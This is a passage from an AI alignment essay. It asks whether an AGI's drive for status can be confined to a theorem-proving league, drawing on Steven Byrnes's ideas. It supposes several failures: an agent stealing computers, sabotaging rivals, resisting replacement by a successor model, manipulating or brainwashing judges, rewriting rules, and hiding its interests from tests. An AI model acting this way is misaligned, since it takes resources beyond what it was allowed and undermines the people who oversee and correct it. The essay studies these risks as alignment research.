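A designer could cap the agent's status reward, for example at 1 unit a week. After a league win worth 1 unit, approval from anywhere else would add nothing until the following week. The cap would add a point at which the drive is satisfied, which Byrnes's formula lacks, so the agent would have less reason to look for admirers.

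A weekly cap on total reward works only when the agent is winning. Suppose the agent finishes last and earns 0 in the league, while admirers elsewhere provide five leaked rewards of 0.2. Those rewards fill the week's allowance even though the agent lost. It is worse if they arrive before the judging session, because then even a win adds nothing and the drive stops responding to the contest. A cap that applied only to reward outside official sessions would avoid both problems.

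A commenter on Byrnes's essay recommended a related idea, risk-averse AI, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The satisfaction such an agent gets from an outcome x levels off, as in

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x).

Suppose a routine proof is certain to earn 1 unit of approval, while an ambitious one has a 50% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing. If the reward levels off, the routine proof gives an expected satisfaction of 0.63 and the ambitious one gives 0.50. An agent that added up approval would choose the ambitious proof, because it earns 5 units on average. Levelling off the reward could therefore discourage the agent from attempting ambitious proofs. Byrnes objected that an agent that prefers a safe reward also has a reason to give pleasing rather than honest advice. A league agent might likewise find flattering the judges safer than trying to impress them.

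### Which options work together?

No option meets all three conditions of a binding.

| Option | Origin | Responds inside the league | Silent outside it | Lasts as the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' approval only | Byrnes | Yes, but also to charm | No, judges can praise anything | Partly, since new idols may emerge |
| Switch on the reward | Standard technique | Only during judging sessions | Reward yes, anticipation no | Yes, if the signal stays secure and up to date |
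| Table position | Standard technique | Yes, but to a score | Reward yes, learned value no | Yes, while the table keeps its meaning |
| Contrast cases | Standard technique | Yes, if they don't swamp the league wins | Only in contests like the examples | Only if the designer keeps adding cases |
| Concept in the world model | Byrnes, with recent work on probes | Yes, but perhaps to daydreams too | Only if the concept is precise | Only with repairs, and not if the concept broadens |
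| Stopping the learning | Byrnes | Yes at first | As well as when learning stopped | No, concepts keep changing |
| Cap on reward | Standard technique | Yes, but more weakly | No, but leaks pay less | Yes, as a limit on size |

The switch excludes a judge's praise for chemistry outside a judging session, and the judge classifier excludes online followers watching a session. Neither excludes a judge's laughter at a joke during the session. Contrast sessions, in which the judges enjoy themselves but think little of the proof, could help the predictor learn to distinguish enjoyment from respect for the proof, if the designer can label them correctly.

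The designer could then add a small, separately capped reward for thinking about the judges' approval at other times:

weekly reward = R(session) + min(0.1, R(thoughts)).

R(session) is approval that passes the switch and the classifier, and R(thoughts) comes from a probe of the agent's world model. If a league win is worth 1 and the agent's concept of the league broadens to include research prizes, the reward from that leak is at most 0.1. This design deliberately violates the second condition slightly to limit how badly it can fail. The agent keeps some of its daily pride, although nobody knows whether a tenth of the reward for a win would sustain the agent through a three-month proof.

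Other combinations work less well. Contrast cases can't correct a predictor that the designer has already frozen. A large reward for table position would outweigh a small one for the judges' regard, so the agent would mostly want the score.

### Test the agent on contests it has never seen

A designer who has trained an agent on contrast cases could test it on contests left out of training. The test contests should differ in kind from the training cases. If the agent has trained on drawing, chess and cooking, another drawing competition is a weak test. The designer could instead leave a whole family of contests out of training, such as every contest with a prize committee.

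The hardest tests would be tasks outside the league that closely resemble it. The same judges could mark essays, or the chemists could put their results in a table with the league's layout. Shared cues like these brought out bad behaviour in the models that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested. The designer should also run the real league under a new name, on a new server and with half the judges replaced, to check that the drive still responds. Without this check, an agent with no status drive could pass, because its drive would never appear outside the league.

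The designer could measure three things in each contest: the status predictor's output, which indicates whether the reward has spread; the critic's estimate, which indicates whether learned value has spread; and whether the agent will give up a guaranteed point to finish ahead of a rival. The agent's choices alone could mislead, because an agent that wanted its designer's approval might hide its interest in other contests if it suspected a test.

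The number of contests tested limits what the designer can conclude. Suppose the designer tests 30 contests and none sets off the drive. If one contest in ten could set it off, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the true rate is probably lower than one in ten. To rule out a rate of one in a hundred with similar confidence, the designer would need about 300 contests, again with none setting off the drive. Both estimates apply only to contests like the ones tested.

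Duan recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to fail. A league agent never stops learning, so its designer would have to repeat the tests on a schedule and whenever the agent encountered a new kind of contest. The old tests alone would miss drift like the toy predictor's. Once the designer uses a contest to correct the agent, that contest becomes part of the training, so the next test needs new contests.

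## Would a status drive that stayed in its contest be safe?

Suppose the designer succeeds, so that the agent cares about its standing only in the theorem-proving league and nothing it learns ever changes that. The binding limits what the agent wants for its own sake, but the agent would still act outside the league to get it. Much of what helps an entrant win comes from outside, including computers, money, clever collaborators and influence over the organisers.

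Researchers call the general problem instrumental convergence. Agents with very different goals tend to want resources and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes expects the problem from any "consequentialist" goal, meaning a desire about how the future turns out. Even a wish for people to feel good could lead a ruthless AGI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Wanting to top a league table is much narrower, but it is also a desire about the future.

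### What extra certainty is worth

Suppose the agent values each season in first place at 1, expects to compete for 100 seasons and wins 90% of them. If it took over a large cluster of other people's computers, it would win 99%. The computers are then worth

100 × (0.99 − 0.90) × 1 = 9,

so the agent has a reason to take them if doing so costs it less than nine seasons in first place. With a horizon of one season, they would be worth only 0.09, and a small cost would put it off.

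A short horizon helps less if the only deterrent is expulsion. Suppose an agent whose attempt fails wins nothing that season or afterwards. Over N seasons, playing fair is worth 0.9N, and an attempt with a chance q of success is worth 0.99Nq. N cancels out, so however many seasons the agent plans for, the attempt is worth more than playing fair whenever q is above 0.9/0.99, or about 91%. A one-season agent is safer mainly because it has less time to prepare.

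It may also be hard to give a brain-like AGI a short horizon. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes a would-be doctor who works towards a distant career because each step appeals now, whatever the discount factor γ. A designer could set γ so low that next season's rewards hardly count, and the agent might still find the thought of winning a hundred titles appealing today.

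Capping the reward for each season changes nothing in this example, because a season never gives a reward above 1. A lifetime cap would help. If only the first 50 titles counted, an agent that expected to win 90 would gain almost nothing from the computers. But it would lose interest in the league after its fiftieth title, and until then it would have a reason to stop the organisers from closing the league.

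The agent's satisfaction could also level off gradually. If *x* titles give a satisfaction of 1 − e^(−x/50), then 90 titles give about 0.835 and 99 give about 0.862. If those totals were certain, the agent would now need a 97% chance of success before it risked expulsion. The commenter who recommended risk-averse AI to Byrnes argued that such an agent would almost never plot to seize power, because it would prefer a smaller guaranteed gain. That argument is reassuring as long as every plot has a fair chance of failing. But Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI that merely fears discovery will wait for a really good plan, and a more capable agent will have better plans.

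Giving the agent other goals doesn't solve the problem either. Byrnes describes an agent that wants two things, with diminishing returns on each. Its utility might be

u = ln x + ln y,

where x is what it spends on the league and y is what it spends on chemistry. It would divide its resources equally between the two, and neither desire would crowd out the other. But doubling its resources would always add 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, to its utility, however rich it already was. The agent would spend less on the league and still want more computers. What would hold it back is a motive that concerns the means themselves, such as an aversion to stealing.

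### Only one entrant can come first

An agent that wants first place gains whenever its rivals do worse, whereas one that simply wanted theorems proved would welcome able rivals. If the reward for finishing in place k out of N is (N − k)/(N − 1), the rewards of 20 entrants always add up to 10, however good their mathematics is.

A simple model of a contest gives the agent's chance of winning as

p = a/(a + b),

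where a is its own strength and b is the combined strength of its rivals. If a is 9 and b is 1, it wins 90% of the time. To win 99%, it can raise its own strength to 99 or cut its rivals' strength to 1/11. Either way, it has to change something by a factor of 11. An agent already near the limit of its ability may find it much cheaper to weaken its rivals. It could withhold useful lemmas, hire away their collaborators, slow down their servers or lobby for rules that exclude them.

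Some of this would look like good conduct. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that people criticise and punish dishonesty partly so that those they admire will associate them with honesty. A league agent might accuse a rival of plagiarism to show the judges how much it cares about originality, and damage that rival at the same time.

The designer's next model would also be a rival, so an agent that wanted to stay first would have a reason to resist being replaced by it. An agent that only wanted theorems proved, no matter by whom, might be glad to make way for a better mathematician.

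The rivalry is weaker if the agent wants the judges' regard rather than first place. Judges can admire two entrants at once, and a win over weak competitors may not impress them. But the agent then has a reason to manipulate the judges.

### Impressing the judges or changing them

Byrnes argues that an AGI that wants immediate human approval will become sycophantic, while one that wants people's eventual approval will brainwash them. Shortening the agent's time horizon may therefore replace brainwashing with sycophancy, a milder failure. A league agent that cared only about this week's session would flatter the judges. One that cared about the next hundred seasons could influence who becomes a judge, pay to train people who like its style, or supply the software judges use to read proofs.

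His pessimist starts from a theory, popular in Byrnes's professional circles, that people generally act to maximise their future prestige. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters claim, but he agrees that prestige is sometimes a very important motive. His scenario involves brainwashed fans because a superintelligence with that motive could find it easier to change people so that they admire it than to earn their admiration, and changing them would have no obvious upper limit.

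Confining the drive to the league reduces the agent's audience from billions of people to perhaps a dozen judges, but it doesn't protect those judges from manipulation. A video classifier that recognises a judge's face will still recognise her after the agent has changed her mind, so the agent would be getting the approval its designer intended from the people its designer intended.

An agent that also wanted to obey the rules could still do harm. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an AGI that wants a certain outcome and also wants to follow social norms will slowly change the norms until they permit the outcome. An agent in a league could propose one reasonable rule change a year, and after twenty years the league might reward little except the kind of proof that agent writes best.

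### Can pride hold the agent back?

Byrnes's optimist replies that Approval Reward also makes people proud of acting in certain ways. This pride isn't a plan to bring anything about. People who care how they would look to a cartoon character don't respond by trying to brainwash it. (The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them.)

Byrnes explains how pride might prevent deception in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA is an older family of training methods that he thinks won't work, but he wants to keep an idea associated with it. He starts from a comparison by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. An agent built to maximise the output of a utility function may edit the function to raise that output. Its designers can prevent this by having it evaluate each plan with the current function,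 which will usually give a low score to editing the function. Similarly, an agent built to maximise a person's approval may brainwash that person. The corresponding remedy is to have it evaluate each plan by the person's present opinion, since hardly anyone approves of being brainwashed.

A real supervisor couldn't inspect every plan, since even an ordinary person considers several a second. The agent would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, and Byrnes thinks people have one. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while Alex is considering the trick, he imagines Hugh as he is now, and this imagined Hugh is appalled. The thought is immediately unpleasant, so Alex tends to drop the plan. Byrnes adds that other motives may still outweigh this one.

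A league agent that thought of drugging a judge might likewise picture her horror and be put off. A reward for table position could never produce this effect, because it doesn't respond to thoughts. Even if the reward did respond to thoughts, the imagined judge may be a poor substitute for the real one. She might have no opinion about a plan too technical for her to follow, such as a subtle change to the software that orders the proofs. One commenter also objected that nothing corrects imagined approval if it diverges from what is good.

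The agent might also change its imagined audience. A commenter on *6 reasons* reported deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional type they had chosen. They wrote that they had once been "pathologically selfless" but now felt proud of things that benefited themselves. This is one person's introspection, but an AGI that could edit its own code might find the same change much easier.

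Confinement could also remove this kind of restraint. The theft of computers would take place outside the league, where a perfectly bound status drive is inactive. If the agent's pride came from the same drive, it would be inactive there too. The designer could count any plan for winning the league as part of the league, so that the agent still imagined the judges' reaction to a theft. But the agent would then be only as scrupulous as it thought the judges were, and this pride would not restrain anything it did for reasons other than winning the league.

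### When nobody can catch it

Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time over whether pride would survive an extreme imbalance of power. He considers himself more scrupulous than average about honesty, and when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. His pessimist thinks this happens only because discovery seems at least slightly possible, and that nothing would hold back a superintelligence that could think of lies nobody would ever detect. On this view, approval keeps people cooperative when they have comparable power and can expose and shame one another, so it can't be expected to restrain something far more powerful than its audience.

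The optimist notes that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, even if he knows it will annoy them and make them think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, he should dread the public disagreement more. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing at that in private as well as in public. Byrnes believes that some people act on such pride even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that those they care about most will despise them for it.

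This is good evidence that pride can persist when a particular act won't be discovered, but those people have all spent their lives among others who could catch them. The pessimist suspects that pride needs occasional renewal from real approval and real shame. People's behavior does deteriorate when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. But he didn't have absolute power, and one politician is weak evidence. The optimist also hopes that if human pride does need renewal, programmers could find the mechanism and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this because of the updating dilemma, since reactions that get no fresh feedback fall out of date.

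Byrnes concludes that a pride robust to extreme power is possible but not automatic, and he is more hopeful about the desire-first route to it than the person-first one. This is a problem for the league's designer, because one of the more practical ways to confine the drive is to choose whose approval counts, which is part of the person-first route.

### Would a wider drive do more harm?

If the drive spread to other contests, the agent would have more to gain from the same resources. Suppose it came to care about 20 contests like the league, and the stolen computers helped equally in each. The computers would then be worth 20 × 9 = 180 to the agent instead of 9, and it would give up much more to get them.

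The risk would also depend on whose regard the agent wanted. An agent that wanted standing among scientific institutions might try to control their journals and prizes. If it wanted standing with states, its audience could include the officials responsible for regulating it or shutting it down. If it wanted the admiration of humanity, the pessimist's scenario would apply to everyone. A designer can protect a dozen judges, perhaps by rotating them and keeping their identities secret, but can't protect all of humanity that way.

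However, a wide audience can also restrain an agent. Suppose the league agent diverts a hospital's computers. The patients' anger doesn't affect its status drive unless the judges hear about it and care. An agent that wanted everybody's respect would have a reason to leave the hospital alone. Byrnes thinks wanting the approval of real people has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones, namely sycophancy and brainwashing.

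The people such an agent might manipulate are therefore the same people whose disapproval might restrain it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how powerful the agent is. While people can still discover what it has done, a wide audience may make it behave better than a narrow one would. Once they can't, a wider audience gives it a reason to deceive or alter more people. For a superintelligence, a drive that stayed in the league would probably be less dangerous than one that spread beyond it, though an agent that wanted to be certain of first place for centuries might still take a great deal from everyone else.

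### Leave the drive out, or confine it?

Byrnes leans towards leaving status-seeking out, and he thinks the drive to feel feared is basically useless for alignment. In *Social status part 2/2*, he says that this drive and the separate drive to feel admired are each much stronger in some people than in others. So a designer could probably leave out the drive to feel feared and keep the drive to feel admired.

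The league doesn't obviously need an entrant that cares about status. A commenter asked Byrnes whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao went into mathematics because others can check the work easily. Byrnes answered that adulation was probably part of it, but that they must also have enjoyed thinking about mathematics all the time. His son, at about eight, would interrupt a dinner conversation about politics to share an exciting fact about perfect squares. An AGI with that sort of curiosity might prove theorems just as well as one driven by status. It might still want other people's computers, but it would not want to beat its rivals or be admired by the judges.

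The best argument for confining the drive is that leaving it out might also remove the wish to follow norms, which comes from the same Approval Reward. Byrnes estimates, from impression rather than measurement, that about 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, and he thinks institutions depend on this far more than on checks and balances. Most judges and police officers, for example, aren't constantly looking for a bribe they could safely take. If AGIs lacked that motivation, society would need rules that worked even when everyone, including the enforcers, was looking for ways around them, and he says no society has ever had such rules. A designer might therefore accept some status-seeking in exchange for norm-following.

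Such a designer could include Approval Reward and try to direct the resulting ambition into a harmless contest. But Byrnes notes that people take their norms from those they admire. For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately defy, the norms of 40-year-olds. An agent that cared only about the approval of the contest's judges would probably learn only the contest's norms, and might have no intrinsic reason to respect anyone else's.

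The designer would therefore want to confine only part of what Approval Reward produces. In a footnote to *6 reasons*, Byrnes distinguishes pride in what one is doing now from the desire to impress a real person in the future. He says the desire to impress is consequentialist and does lead to instrumental convergence. Ideally, the agent would feel pride everywhere but want to impress people only in the league. But both motives come from the same reward, and nobody has shown how to limit one without limiting the other.

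Leaving out the status drive may also make the agent worse at reading people. An agent that had never minded losing might not recognise a beaten rival's humiliation. Byrnes has a similar worry about leaving out spite, and suggests setting it very low or perhaps including it only during training. A designer could try the same with the status drive, and would then have a weak drive to confine instead of a strong one.

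A designer who only wants good proofs is better off leaving the drive out, because curiosity and a proof checker can motivate the agent without rivalry. Confining the drive to one contest makes more sense for a designer who needs Approval Reward for honesty and norm-following and can't get that reward without some ambition. Even if the drive stayed within the league, that designer would still have to limit the agent's access to computers and protect the judges from the agent.
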